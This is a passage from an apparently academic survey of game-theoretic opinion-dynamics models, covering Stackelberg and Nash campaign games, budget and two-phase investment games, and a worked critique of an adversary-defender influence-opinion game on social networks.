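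Such planning takes a lot of computation. Gentil and Bhaya compare two horizon-planning methods with one-step play, in which each player ignores its rival. The players' goals are +2 and −2. On a network of ten people, horizon planning brings everyone's opinion to 0. Under one-step play, opinions oscillate around 0 if the players move simultaneously, and the second mover achieves its goal if they take turns. The one-step calculations took at most about a quarter of a second on networks of up to 125 people. The faster horizon method took around 300 seconds on the largest networks, and the slower one took more than 250 seconds for ten people.

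Mandel and Venel study a very long contest in which two players with opposite opinions each target one person per round and care about the average opinion over the whole contest. If attention links everyone and averaging would lead to consensus, patient players can both guarantee the same long-run average, whatever the initial opinions and without knowing how long the game will last. Each must balance spreading its opinion through influential people against undoing the rival's latest move. Only the undoing matters in highly symmetric networks, while in strongly hierarchical ones players should target influential people regardless of current opinions. When the players' influence is small and equal, and people are equally easy to influence, both should target the person with the highest eigenvector centrality, so the long game reduces to a one-shot choice.

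Looking ahead also matters when money is limited, even if opinions do not carry over. *Online and Offline Dynamic Influence Maximization Games Over Social Networks* (Bastopcu, Etesami and Başar, 2023) studies players who must spread one budget over many campaigns, each aimed at a new group of people. Spending changes initial opinions by the rule of Christia and colleagues, and DeGroot averaging follows. If the players know all the groups' opinions in advance, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. If two players see each group only when it arrives, a learning rule that keeps adjusting the value of saved money comes close to that equilibrium, with a shortfall per campaign that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of campaigns.

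In some of the literature, the network's members are the planners. These models are mostly *differential games*, in which time is continuous and each player chooses a whole path of effort. In *Consensus as a Nash Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game* (2017), each member minimises a personal cost over a fixed period, and the game has a unique open-loop equilibrium. In Jond's *Differential Game Strategies for Social Networks with Self-Interested Individuals* (2024), each member's cost combines effort throughout the game with disagreement with neighbours at the end. For stubborn members, it also includes the distance between their final and initial opinions. Jond derives the equilibrium paths explicitly and adds a *receding-horizon* version, in which members repeatedly replan from current opinions. In simulations on the friendship network of a karate club, the outcomes include consensus, polarisation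 and scattered disagreement. Jond and Yıldız's *A Game Approach to Multi-dimensional Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2024) adds several linked topics and an unknown outside disturbance, against which each member plans for the worst case. The strategies are tested on a simulated network of five people.

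## Games in which one player moves first

Rival campaigns rarely start on the same day. If the group in favour of the bypass books its meetings a week before its opponents, the opponents can study that plan before spending anything. In a *Stackelberg game*, the *leader* acts first, and the *follower* sees this action and responds. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when the leader chooses the action that is best for itself, given the follower's best response.

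In the budget game with separate budgets, moving first makes no difference, because neither camp's best plan depends on the other's. Order matters when one player's action changes what the other wants to do or can do.

### Solving a game backwards

*Backward induction* means solving the last move first. Take the one-person example from the section on repeated control, where the players' goals are +1 and −1 and both effort penalties are 1, and let player 1 move first. Player 2's best response to a push u₁ is still (−1 − u₁)/2, so the opinion will end at (u₁ − 1)/2. Player 1 puts this into its own cost, which becomes

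((u₁ − 3)/2)² + u₁².

This is lowest at u₁ = 0.6.

| Player 1's push | Player 2's response | Final opinion | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (Stackelberg) | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.80 | 1.28 |
| 1 (Nash) | −1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Player 1 pushes less than in the Nash equilibrium because it foresees that the follower will respond to every extra unit with half a unit in the opposite direction. Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium, and the follower gains more than the leader. A leader can never do worse than in the Nash equilibrium if the follower has only one best response to each action, because the leader could always choose its Nash action.

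The result depends on player 1 being committed to its choice. Once player 2 has pushed by −0.8, player 1 would prefer to push by 0.9. If player 1 could revise its choice and player 2 could respond again, they would end up back at ±1. A leader therefore needs an action it cannot easily undo, such as a signed advertising contract.

### Fixed schedules and rules that react

In a campaign with several rounds, a leader can commit to a fixed *open-loop* schedule or to a *feedback* rule that reacts to current opinions, as in the simultaneous game. With an open-loop schedule, the players need to know only the initial opinions and how opinions evolve, whereas a feedback rule requires them to see everyone's current opinion in every round. Real campaigns fall somewhere in between, since they see a few sample polls.

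The difference between the open-loop and feedback versions shows up if the one-person game lasts two rounds and the person has no stubbornness. In the open-loop version, player 1 announces both of its pushes, and player 2 then chooses both of its own. In the feedback version, player 1 moves first in each round, after seeing the current opinion.

| Type of plan | Pushes in round 1 | Pushes in round 2 | Opinion after each round | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
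|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 0.83, −1.17 | 0.33, −0.50 | −0.33, −0.50 | 4.83 | 2.31 |
| Feedback | 0.86, −1.20 | 0.67, −0.67 | −0.33, −0.33 | 4.75 | 2.76 |

When the players move simultaneously, each player's cost is 7 in the open-loop equilibrium and about 5.8 in the feedback equilibrium, so both again do better with a leader.

The open-loop leader announces a weak second push because announcing a stronger one would make the follower push harder in round one. After round one that reason is gone, and the leader would rather push by 0.67 than by the promised 0.33. The schedule works only if the follower believes the leader will stick to it. A feedback plan doesn't depend on this belief, because the leader's rule is its best choice for any opinion round one produces. It also restrains the follower, who knows that driving the opinion lower in round one will bring a harder push from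 the leader in round two.

### When both camps share one person's attention

In the budget game, the order of moves starts to matter once the two camps compete for limited room to spend on the same people. Dhamal and colleagues study a cap of one unit on the camps' combined spending on each person. For example, a resident might be willing to give campaigners only one hour in total.

On the line of three people, a unit of spending is again worth 0.267 at the centre and 0.167 at an end. If each camp has one unit and its own cap, both choose the centre, so the net effect is 0 whoever moves first.

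Under a shared cap, suppose camp A moves first. If A puts its unit on the centre, B has to use an end, and the net effect is 0.267 − 0.167 = +0.1. If A chooses an end, B takes the centre and the net effect is −0.1. If A puts a fraction x on the centre, B would fill the remaining 1 − x there, for a net effect of 0.1(2x − 1). A therefore does best to occupy the centre completely. If B moves first, it does the same, and the net effect is −0.1.

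The first mover's advantage can grow with the budgets. When each player has two units, A takes the centre and one end, which leaves room only at the other end. B can therefore spend only one of its two units, and the net effect is +0.267.

Moving first can be an advantage here because the leader's move takes options away from the follower. In zero-sum games, revealing a move first can usually only help the opponent.

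If both camps move at once under a shared cap, the game can have infinitely many equilibria, which is why Dhamal and colleagues study sequential play. On the line, any division of the centre's attention is a Nash equilibrium as long as each camp spends the rest of its unit on the ends, because neither camp can get more of the centre. The net effect can therefore be anything from −0.1 to +0.1.

A leader may even do well to spend on someone who is not its own best target. Suppose people give the two camps different weights, so that a unit of spending on each person has these values:

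| | Left end | Centre | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Value to B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If A moves first and takes the left end, B takes the centre and A finishes 0.10 behind. If A takes the centre, B takes the right end and A finishes 0.08 ahead. In general, the leader can choose by scoring each person as their value to the leader, plus any amount by which their value to the follower exceeds that of the last person the follower will spend on. Here that last person is worth 0.10 to B, so the left end, centre and right end score 0.20, 0.38 and 0.10. The leader does not know in advance who the last person will be, so the method of Dhamal and colleagues tries each candidate. The number of candidates is at most about the number of units in the two budgets combined, so the method is fast even on large networks.

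Dhamal and colleagues computed the effect on two real networks: the karate club, with 34 members and 78 ties, and NetHEPT, which links 15,233 physicists by joint papers. Each camp had 5 units in the karate club and 100 units in NetHEPT. Everyone's initial opinion was 0. Each person divided a fixed total weight at random among their initial opinion and the two camps, and split the remaining weight equally among their contacts.

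| Network | Weight outside the network | Sum with separate caps | Sum if A leads | Sum if B leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 0.1 | −0.07 | 2.81 | −1.87 |
| Karate club | 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.54 | −0.89 |
| Karate club | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| NetHEPT | 0.1 | 7.69 | 28.51 | −19.27 |
| NetHEPT | 0.5 | 2.85 | 7.48 | −3.68 |
| NetHEPT | 0.9 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

Moving first helps most when people are influenced mainly by one another, and on the NetHEPT network it makes no difference when peer influence is very weak. A likely reason is that strong peer influence makes both camps want the same well-connected people. When peer influence is weak, each camp wants the people who give it the most weight, and those people tend to give the rival little because each person's total weight is fixed.

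The shifts per person are small. With an outside weight of 0.5, moving first on NetHEPT gives A an average opinion of about 0.0005, compared with 0.045 in the karate club. The ties are real but the weights are random, so the results are better evidence of how the advantage varies than of how large it would be in a real campaign.

### Moving first without knowing enough

A leader also has to act before it knows how people will react, while a follower can observe their reactions first. Dhamal and colleagues model this with a leader that knows only a range for the weight each person gives to each camp and to their own initial opinion, and a follower that knows the exact values. The leader looks for the plan whose worst-case result is best, an approach known as *robust optimization*. It still knows how much weight people give one another, so it also knows r.

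On the line, suppose A estimates that each of the three people gives it a weight of 0.1. Any of these estimates could be wrong by a fraction ε, but A knows that the true weights add up to 0.3. Spending one unit on the centre gives A 0.267 if the estimates are right and 0.267(1 − ε) in the worst case. If A instead spends 0.24 on the centre and 0.38 on each end, r times spending is the same for all three people, and A gets 0.190 however the total weight is divided among them.

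The spread plan is better when ε exceeds about 0.29. Below that, A should still put everything on the centre. At ε = 0.5, the spread plan guarantees 0.190 and the concentrated plan only 0.133. But if A's estimates are right, the spread plan gives A 0.190 instead of the 0.267 it would get from the concentrated plan.

In the karate club simulation, the leader's best plan also targets one person until the possible error in individual weights exceeds 60%, then spreads the money, with more going to people who give the leader's camp more weight. For a wide range of errors, the leader's worst-case estimate falls a good deal, but its actual result does not change because it still picks the same person.

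The simulation probably understates the harm of uncertainty, because the leader's ranges are centred on the true weights and its best guess is therefore always correct. A campaign that systematically misjudges who listens to it could spend its whole budget on the wrong person and lose much more. Dhamal and colleagues also treat the chance to occupy good targets separately from the risk of choosing them badly, and leave open how a leader should weigh one against the other.

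### Campaigns in two phases

A camp can lower this risk by keeping some of its money for later, but money spent early has more time to affect opinions. *Optimal Multiphase Investment Strategies for Influencing Opinions in a Social Network* analyses this choice for a two-phase campaign, in which opinions at the end of the first phase become the initial opinions of the second. In the simplest version, the weights people give to the camps do not change.

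A unit spent on person j in the second phase is then worth r_j times the weight j gives the camp, as in the one-phase game. For a unit spent in the first phase, a different centrality s replaces r:

s_j = θ_j r_j + Σ_i m_ij s_i.

First-phase spending matters only as far as people carry their opinions into the second phase, so its effect depends on θ. On the line, with θ = 0.3, the centre has r = 2.67 and s = 1.73. A unit spent there is worth 0.267 in the second phase but only 0.173 in the first, so a camp does best to save its whole budget for the second. If people keep giving half their weight to one another, spending on the centre early is better only when θ is above about 0.46. A camp that considers only the first phase would spend its whole budget then and lose about a third of the possible effect. Each camp's best plan still doesn't depend on its rival's, so the order of moves does not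 matter here.

The plans do depend on each other in Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues (2018), *A Two Phase Investment Game for Competitive Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, where people listen more to the camp they already favour. If a person gives the two camps a total weight c and starts a phase with opinion x, the weights on A and B are

c(1 + θx)/2 and c(1 − θx)/2.

In a one-person example, the person starts at 0, listens to nobody else, has θ = 1/2 and gives the other half of their weight to the camps. A camp with ten units and no rival could raise the final opinion to 1.25 by spending everything in the first phase, or to 2.5 by spending everything in the second. The best plan is to spend three units in the first phase and seven in the second, which gives 2.78, because the first-phase spending makes the person more receptive in the second.

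If both camps have ten units, each spends eight early and two late at the Nash equilibrium. Competition makes camps spend earlier because an early lead now makes the rival's later spending less effective, as well as making their own more effective. A camp that kept to the three-and-seven split against a rival playing eight and two would end with the opinion at −0.78 instead of 0.

For general networks, Dhamal and colleagues prove that a camp never needs to target more than one person per phase. Each camp therefore either spends nothing or chooses one person for each phase and divides its budget between the phases. A pure equilibrium may not exist, but if nobody distrusts anyone and initial opinions lie between −1 and +1, a mixed one does, and linear programming can find it. Each camp fixes its plan for both phases at the start, so this is an open-loop game. In the one-person example, letting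 the camps see opinions between phases would change nothing, because in the second phase they could only spend what they had left. With more people, a camp might want to switch targets.

Dhamal and colleagues computed equilibria for the karate club network, giving each camp a budget of five units and everyone an initial opinion of 0.1. As stubbornness rises, the camps move their spending from the second phase to the first. When it is high, both put their whole budget on the same person in the first phase. A short-sighted camp therefore loses nothing when stubbornness is high, but it loses a lot when stubbornness is low and most of the budget should go to the second phase.

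A camp that planned ahead but ignored its rival did almost as well as one playing the equilibrium, although the one-person example shows that ignoring a rival can hurt a camp. Dhamal and colleagues suspect that the small network explains the result, but they did not compute equilibria for larger networks. On NetHEPT, even the calculation for a single camp took about three hours.

### A population that chooses how open to be

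The followers in the games so far have been rival campaigns, but in *Steering Opinion through Dynamic Stackelberg Optimization* (Rastgoftar, 2025) they are members of the public. The leaders ignore everyone else's opinions but can shift their own stated opinions, so they are not stubborn in the strict sense. The followers choose their *openness*, 1 − θ, in every round. Both groups want opinions to settle at 0 and disagree only over who makes the effort, since the leaders want to shift as little as possible and the followers want to stay as closed as possible.

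The leaders use the Bellman equation to plan over all the remaining rounds, which gives a feedback rule that depends on current opinions. The followers look one round ahead and minimise the square of the sum of their next opinions plus a penalty on openness. The squared sum is zero both for a public split evenly between −1 and +1 and for one that agrees on 0.

To solve each round, the algorithm computes the leaders' best shifts for a given openness, then the followers' best openness for those shifts, and repeats until the answers stop changing. There is no proof that they always do. When they do, each group's choice is a best response to the other's, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. A Stackelberg leader would also account for how its shift changes the followers' openness. In the one-person game at the start of this section, the same procedure would give pushes of ±1 instead of the Stackelberg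 pushes of 0.6 and −0.8.

Rastgoftar simulates 96 ordinary people and two leaders, whose opinions start at −1 and +1, over about 20 rounds. The leaders' cost falls to zero. This is weak evidence that the steering works, because the cost covers only the remaining rounds and the simulation puts no penalty on final opinions, so the cost would shrink towards the end even if opinions barely moved.

### An adversary who changes who hears whom

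In *Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation* (Li, Chen and Zhao, 2023), the leader is a defender who tries to keep support for a harmful idea low by spending a limited budget on persuasion that lowers people's initial opinions. An adversary then picks a few network members as attackers and shows each one's opinion to a limited number of extra people. Each new link takes a share p of the target's attention, and the target's other weights shrink accordingly.

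Li and colleagues assume that p is small, since strangers usually influence people less than friends do. Their approximation then implies that showing attacker u's opinion to person v raises the sum of final opinions by about

p (1 − θ_v) r_v × (x_u − the average opinion v hears now).

The best attackers are the people with the highest opinions. The best targets are influential and open, and currently hear low opinions.

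The most central person is not always the best target. In the line of three with θ = 1/2, the final opinions are 7/12, 1/6 and 1/12, so the adversary would use the first person as its attacker. Showing that person's opinion to the centre raises the sum by 0.333p, compared with 0.347p for the far end. The far end is the better target, despite its lower r, because it hears only the centre, while the centre already listens to the first person.

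The defender chooses before it knows which links the adversary will add, so it looks for the persuasion plan that keeps the total lowest under the worst attack. Li and colleagues solve this with a projected subgradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the plan to reduce the damage from the current worst attack and brings it back within the budget. They report that it controls opinions effectively in simulations on real social networks. Because the formula for the attack assumes p is small, it becomes less accurate if a platform's recommendations give strangers a large share of people's attention.

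In *When Influencers Compete on Social Networks*, a designer chooses the network's ties, and then both the designer and an adversary can influence people's initial opinions. The best network depends on who wins a person whom both players try to influence. If the designer wins and ties are worth building, the equilibrium network is a type of star. If the adversary wins, it is a regular network, in which everyone has the same number of ties, so there is no hub for the adversary to target.

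## A model with fast messages and slow opinions

In the games so far, campaigns mostly act directly on people's opinions. Real campaigns post messages and rely on people to pass them on, and messages spread much faster than people change their minds. If opponents of the bypass post a film of the wood that the road would cut through, most of the town may see it within a day, while opinions about the road shift over weeks. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (Bayiz, Amini and colleagues, 2025) treats the spread of messages and the change of opinions as two linked processes that run at different speeds.

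The game has an adversary, who wants to move opinions to a target that both players know, and a defender, who wants everyone to keep their initial opinion. In each round the adversary posts a message and the defender, as the follower in a Stackelberg game, posts a reply. A message is a point in the same space as the opinions, so a post at −1 promotes the opinion −1. Both messages spread until interest fades, and then everyone updates their opinion once.

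Whether messages change faster than opinions depends on the setting, and the game fits online platforms. *On a Co-evolving Opinion-Leadership Model in Social Networks* (2026) contrasts these platforms, where someone can become influential very quickly while opinions on specific issues stay fairly stable, with offline communities, where people soon adjust what they say under peer pressure but reputations take longer to build.

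### Building the network from opinions

Bayiz and colleagues do not fix in advance who listens to whom. An interaction kernel ψ gives the chance that two people interact from their opinions, and the weight person i gives to person j is

w_ij = ψ(x_i, x_j) / Σ_k ψ(x_i, x_k),

where the sum runs over everybody except i. Nobody gives weight to themselves, and each row sums to 1 as usual. Bayiz and colleagues give no formula for ψ, so the examples here use exp(−d²/2σ²), the bell-shaped function of distance from the section on stubborn agents, with σ = 1.

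Suppose three people have opinions −1, 0 and 1. The kernel is 0.607 for two people one unit apart and 0.135 for two people two units apart. The person at −1 therefore gives the middle person a weight of 0.607/(0.607 + 0.135) = 0.82 and the person at 1 the remaining 0.18. The middle person gives each of the other two a weight of 0.5.

Dividing by the row total hides how isolated a person is. If the person at 1 moved to 3, they would have a 1% chance of interacting with the middle person and almost no chance of interacting with the person at the other end. Their weights would still sum to 1, with 97% on the middle person.

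Because the players recompute W from current opinions in every round, a message that moves a group also changes whom the group hears next. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, says that opinions and ties arguably change at comparable speeds in real life and adapt to each other. But real ties have some inertia. The game leaves this out, so two sisters who fall out over the road lose touch as fast as two strangers would.

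### How evidence accumulates

A message from the defender counts as +1 and one from the adversary as −1. Let p_d list each person's chance of seeing the defender's message directly, and p_a the same for the adversary's. These chances come from the kernel too, applied to the distance between the message and the person's opinion, so a post mainly reaches people who already hold similar views. Within a round, time runs in small steps s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the evidence evolves by

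y(s+1) = αW y(s) + p_d e^(−κ_d s) − p_a e^(−κ_a s).

Here α is the probability that people share what they have received, and κ_d and κ_a are the rates at which interest in the two messages fades. Equal amounts of the two messages cancel each other.

Bayiz and colleagues describe y(s) as the evidence a person has accumulated by step s. In the equation, however, a person's own y(s) does not carry over to the next step, because W has zeros on its diagonal. So y(s) is the evidence arriving at one step, and the accumulated amount is the sum over all steps, written Y here. Adding up the equation from y(0) = 0 gives

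Y = (I − αW)⁻¹ (c_d p_d − c_a p_a), where c = 1/(1 − e^(−κ)) for each message.

The term in brackets is what people see directly, and the matrix in front of it adds what reaches them through others. In the synthetic run α is 0.3, so if everyone has the same direct exposure, 70% of a person's evidence comes straight from the players, 21% through one other person and 9% through longer chains.

Bayiz and colleagues print e^(−κ)/(1 − e^(−κ)) instead of c. Their equation sums the fading terms from s = 0, but the printed formula is the sum from s = 1, so it leaves out the first and strongest showing. If interest died right after the first step, people would still have seen each message once, yet the printed formula would give no evidence. When both messages fade at the same rate, the error only shrinks all evidence by a common factor. When the rates differ, it overstates the relative evidence from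 the message that lasts longer. For κ_a = 0.5 and κ_d = 1, someone equally likely to see both messages receives 1.61 times as much evidence from the adversary as from the defender under the correct sum, and 2.65 times as much under the printed one.

Suppose the three people are at −1, 0 and 1, the adversary posts at −1, the defender posts at 0, and only the first showing counts, so c = 1 for both.

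| Opinion | Chance of seeing the defender's post | Chance of seeing the adversary's post | Direct evidence | Total evidence Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | +0.39 | +0.44 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | +0.47 | +0.57 |

The person at −1 sees more of the adversary's post, but the other two mostly pass on the defender's, which weakens the evidence from −0.39 to −0.25.

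### How opinions change

The learning rate here is η|Y_i|, a constant times the size of the person's evidence, so people who have received a lot of one-sided evidence move further. What they move towards also depends on Y_i. A *sigmoid* function ς, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, turns the evidence into a weight on the defender's message u_d, and the adversary's message u_a gets the rest:

m_i = ς(Y_i) u_d + (1 − ς(Y_i)) u_a

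x_i(t+1) = θ x_i(0) + (1 − θ) [x_i(t) + η|Y_i| (m_i − x_i(t))].

Bayiz and colleagues write λ where this formula has 1 − θ, call it "stubbornness" and set it to 0.7. In their equation, λ multiplies the current opinion and the pull of the messages, while 1 − λ multiplies the initial opinion. A value of 0.7 therefore means θ = 0.3, so people in the model are much less stubborn than a stubbornness of 0.7 would imply. Only the name is wrong, since the equation follows the convention of Proskurnikov and Tempo, who call λ susceptibility.

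In this example of one update, a person starts at 0 and stays anchored there, with θ = 0.3, η = 0.5 and evidence −0.4. The defender's message is at 0 and the adversary's is at −1. Bayiz and colleagues do not specify ς, so the example uses the usual choice, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−Y)).

The learning rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The logistic function gives the defender's message a weight of 0.401 and the adversary's 0.599, so m = −0.599. The person's opinion moves a fifth of the way to m, reaching −0.120, and the pull of the initial opinion then brings it back to 0.7 × −0.120 = −0.084.

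A reader who followed the printed label and used θ = 0.7 would get −0.036. If the messages and evidence stayed the same for many rounds, the gap would widen, with the opinion settling at about −0.19 for θ = 0.3 and −0.05 for θ = 0.7.

### Comparison with the baseline

Unlike in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the update does not include neighbours' opinions. Other people matter only because they pass on messages, and their opinions matter only because the kernel uses them to determine who hears whom.

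On the line of three people with initial opinions (1, 0, 0), the baseline with θ = 1/2 moves opinions to (7/12, 1/6, 1/12) even without a campaign. In the message game, they stay at (1, 0, 0) as long as nobody has net evidence. If a campaign has already moved them, they drift back toward their initial values. With θ = 0.3, the gap shrinks by 30% in each round without net evidence, so 17% of the shift is left after five such rounds.

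Bayiz and colleagues count this as an advantage over Friedkin–Johnsen models, in which all neighbours influence a person at once, whatever each is spreading at the time. In their game, a friend who has seen neither post has no effect. The drawback is that ordinary conversation has no effect either. A resident surrounded by firm supporters of the road is not influenced by them unless one of the players has posted something.

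The model also treats someone who has heard a great deal from both sides like someone who has heard nothing. A person who starts at 0.6, gets equal attention from players at +1 and −1 and listens to no one else stays at 0.6 in this model, but ends at 0 in the Social Influence Game of Tumu and colleagues.

### What the formulas imply

The update doesn't cap the learning rate at 1, and above 1 an opinion overshoots. With η = 0.5, this happens when the evidence exceeds 2 in absolute value. If the person at 0 has evidence −4, the learning rate is 2, the blend m is −0.98 and the new opinion is −1.37, beyond the adversary's message at −1. With the same messages and evidence, the next two opinions are −0.41 and −1.09, and the swings shrink until the opinion settles near −0.81. At a learning rate above about 2.4, the swings would grow.

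Evidence can be this large, since with α = 0.3 it can reach 1.43c, which exceeds 2 when κ is below about 1.25. Bayiz and colleagues do not report the fading rates, so we can't tell from their paper whether any opinions overshot. Their Facebook run uses η = 1, for which evidence above 1 is enough to cause overshooting. A learning rate of 1 − e^(−η|Y|) would behave almost the same for small evidence and could never exceed 1.

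Bayiz and colleagues also describe each person as predominantly influenced by one of the players, and ς(Y) as the probability of moving towards the defender's message, but their formula moves everybody towards a blend. Of 100 people like the one in the example, a random choice would move about 60 to −0.14 and leave the other 40 at 0, whereas the formula moves all 100 to −0.084. The average is the same, but the individual opinions differ, and the next round's network depends on them. Blending therefore hides some of the splitting that the model is meant to study.

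The defender can lose by persuading people. In the three-person example, with θ = 0.3, η = 0.5 and everyone at their initial opinion, the person at −1 moves to −0.96, the middle person to −0.06 and the person at 1 to 0.73. The person at 1 moves most because both messages lie far below their opinion and strong evidence for the defender means a high learning rate. This happens although the adversary hardly reached them and their evidence favours the defender. The defender wants opinions to stay where they are, but a post at 0 pulls a person at 1 downwards even when it outweighs the adversary's.

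The defender does best when the evidence cancels. If the defender in this example also posted at −1, and both posts faded at the same rate, each person would be equally likely to see either post. The evidence would be zero for all three people, and nobody's opinion would change. This would be absurd as a real campaign, since the defender would be repeating the adversary's message. It works in the model because the sign of the evidence depends on who posts, not on what the post argues for.

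The players' costs discourage this but do not rule it out. The defender's cost in each round is the squared distances of opinions from their initial values, weighted by a matrix Q_d, plus the square of its own message, weighted by R_d. The adversary's cost has the same form, but it measures distance from the adversary's target and uses the weights Q_a and R_a. Bayiz and colleagues print both problems as maximisations, though the text makes clear that the players minimise these costs. A message at 0 adds no cost, and a more extreme message adds more, whether or not anyone sees it.

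In the synthetic run, a post one unit from 0 carries a penalty of 80 for the defender and 20 for the adversary. The defender therefore benefits from copying an adversary's post at −1 only if doing so prevents squared shifts totaling more than 80. For example, if 3,000 people would each have moved by 0.2, the total is 120.

### Solving the game approximately

With 3,000 people and two dimensions, the state of the game is a list of 6,000 numbers, and each player needs a rule that says what to post for every such list. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (2019) gives the usual reason for settling for less. Exact methods for nonlinear games need exponential time and memory, whereas efficient methods exist when the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic. Bayiz and colleagues turn their game into a series of such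 problems:

1. Group the population into clusters and treat each cluster as one person located at its centre.
2. Predict the path of the centres over the next H rounds, assuming that both players keep repeating their last message.
3. Linearise the update around this path. The matrices A, B_a and B_d record how a small change in the centres, the adversary's message or the defender's message changes the centres one round later.
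4. Find the defender's best rule against the adversary's previous rule, and then the adversary's best rule against the defender's new one.
5. Recompute the path and the matrices, and repeat step 4 up to a maximum reasoning level, which is 10. Then solve the defender's problem once more.
6. Play these rules for a short time, observe the real opinions, update the clusters and plan again.

Step 4 is manageable because fixing the opponent's rule leaves a problem with only one decision-maker. If the adversary reacts to the centres s by posting K_a s, its reaction becomes part of how the centres move, and A + B_a K_a takes the place of A. What remains is a *linear-quadratic regulator* problem, the standard problem of steering a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost. Its solution is again a linear rule, which the *Riccati recursion* finds by working backwards from the last round. With one cluster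 and one round to go, the best post is

u = −[BQA/(R + B²Q)] s,

so a player with a larger R reacts less.

As printed, the cost in this step penalises deviations from the predicted path and includes neither player's goal. Minimising this cost would only keep opinions near the path on which both players repeat themselves. The published code presumably measures distance from the goals instead.

For step 6, Bayiz and colleagues update the existing clusters by splitting and merging them. They split a cluster when its *bimodality coefficient*, (skewness² + 1)/kurtosis, exceeds 0.55 along the direction in which the cluster is most spread out. The coefficient is 1/3 for a normal distribution and 1 for two equal groups at two points. It is 5/9, just above the threshold, for both a uniform distribution and an exponential one, which has a single peak and a long tail, so the rule sometimes splits clusters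 that do not have two peaks. They merge two clusters when each centre lies within one standard deviation of the other, measured along the line between them.

The model treats each cluster as a person, and a person gives no weight to themselves, so a cluster in the reduced network gives no weight to itself. Its members therefore do not pass messages to one another, even though they are the most like-minded people in the network. If the cost also counts each cluster once, as the printed formulas suggest, a cluster of 20 people matters as much to the players as one of 1,000. Under that count, with thirty clusters that would each move by 0.2, a defender who copies the adversary prevents a cost of only 1.2, so copying is never worth the 80 it costs.

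### Reasoning levels

Bayiz and colleagues present the repetition in step 5 as a model of limited human reasoning, in which each player assumes that the opponent thinks one level less deeply. This is *level-k* reasoning, which *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Guan, Maity and colleagues, 2020) applies to a chase between two vehicles in a wind field. In that chase, level-0 players move at random, and a level-k player responds as well as possible to a level-(k − 1) opponent. In the influence game, a level-0 player repeats its last message.

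*Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) notes that a player with a fixed level misjudges any opponent who is not exactly one level below, and can do badly as a result. Guan and colleagues therefore let each vehicle estimate the other's level from its movements. Bayiz and colleagues give both players the same maximum level and do not have them estimate each other's.

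Ten levels may hardly limit a player. In the one-person game from the section on repeated control, steps 4 and 5 amount to the sequential play described there, and by level 10 both players' pushes are within a millionth of their Nash equilibrium values of ±1.

Like Rastgoftar's method, this one does not find the Stackelberg equilibrium, because the adversary takes the defender's rule as fixed when it chooses its push.

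### Why the result is only a local approximation

Bayiz and colleagues aim for a *local feedback Stackelberg equilibrium*. *The computation of approximate feedback Stackelberg equilibria* (Li, Sojoudi and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a set of rules, one per player and round, such that no player can gain by slightly changing its action. The follower's rule depends on both the current state and the action the leader has just taken. In the influence game's algorithm, the defender's rule depends only on the clusters' positions, so the adversary anticipates the defender's replies in later rounds but not its reply to the message the adversary is about to post. The defender responds once more in the last step, but this does not fix the problem because the adversary has already chosen.

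The resulting error could be large. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues give an example with quadratic costs in which the Stackelberg equilibrium is arbitrarily far from the Nash equilibrium. They also explain that a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium may not exist, because the follower's best response can jump as the leader's action changes, and the leader's problem may then have no solution.

Linearising makes the result local. Suppose σ = 1 and two clusters lie six units apart. A post at the centre of one cluster has a chance of about 15 in a billion of reaching a member at the centre of the other, and a small change to the post barely raises that chance. A linear approximation around the current post therefore contains almost no information about the distant cluster. If that cluster were the better target, the adversary could find it only by a large jump, which the method never makes.

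There is no proof that the procedure converges, either. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues note that earlier methods based on repeated linear-quadratic approximations lack convergence guarantees, and prove exponential convergence for their own method under certain conditions, but Bayiz and colleagues offer no such proof. Gentil and Bhaya's convergence argument for sequential play needs an exact potential, and nobody has shown that this game has one. Replanning from observed opinions keeps prediction errors from building up, but it doesn't reveal whether a quite different plan would have been better.

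### The synthetic run

The first experiment uses an artificial population with these settings:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| People | 3,000 |
| Opinion dimensions | 2 |
| Stubbornness θ | 0.3 (printed as λ = 0.7) |
| Learning-rate constant η | 0.5 |
| Sharing probability α | 0.3 |
| Kernel width σ | 1 |
| Maximum reasoning level | 10 |
| Defender's weight on opinions, Q_d | 1 in each dimension |
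| Defender's weight on its messages, R_d | 80 in each dimension |
| Adversary's weight on its messages, R_a | 20 in each dimension |

The adversary cares only about the first dimension, where it wants everyone at −1. The defender wants both dimensions to stay as they were. The model penalizes the defender four times as heavily for extreme posts because, as Bayiz and colleagues explain, a defender has to remain neutral.

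The population splits, with the adversary moving a few nearby clusters towards its target and the defender holding the rest near their initial opinions. Bayiz and colleagues attribute the adversary's success to its use of the second dimension, where it has no goal of its own. The adversary matches a dense cluster's position there so that its posts reach many people, whom it can then pull along the first dimension. They call the result the adversary's own echo chamber.

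The kernel shows why this works. Suppose a dense cluster is centred at (0, 1.5). A post at (−1, 0) has a 0.20 chance of reaching the centre, and a post at (−1, 1.5) has a 0.61 chance. The adversary's penalty is 65 for the second post and 20 for the first, because the penalty covers both dimensions. A defender who posts at (0, 0) incurs no penalty and has a 0.32 chance of reaching the centre, but moving the post to (0, 1.5) would incur a penalty of 180. Residents drawn towards the adversary's position are also closer to its next post and more likely to hear from one another, so each success makes the next one easier.

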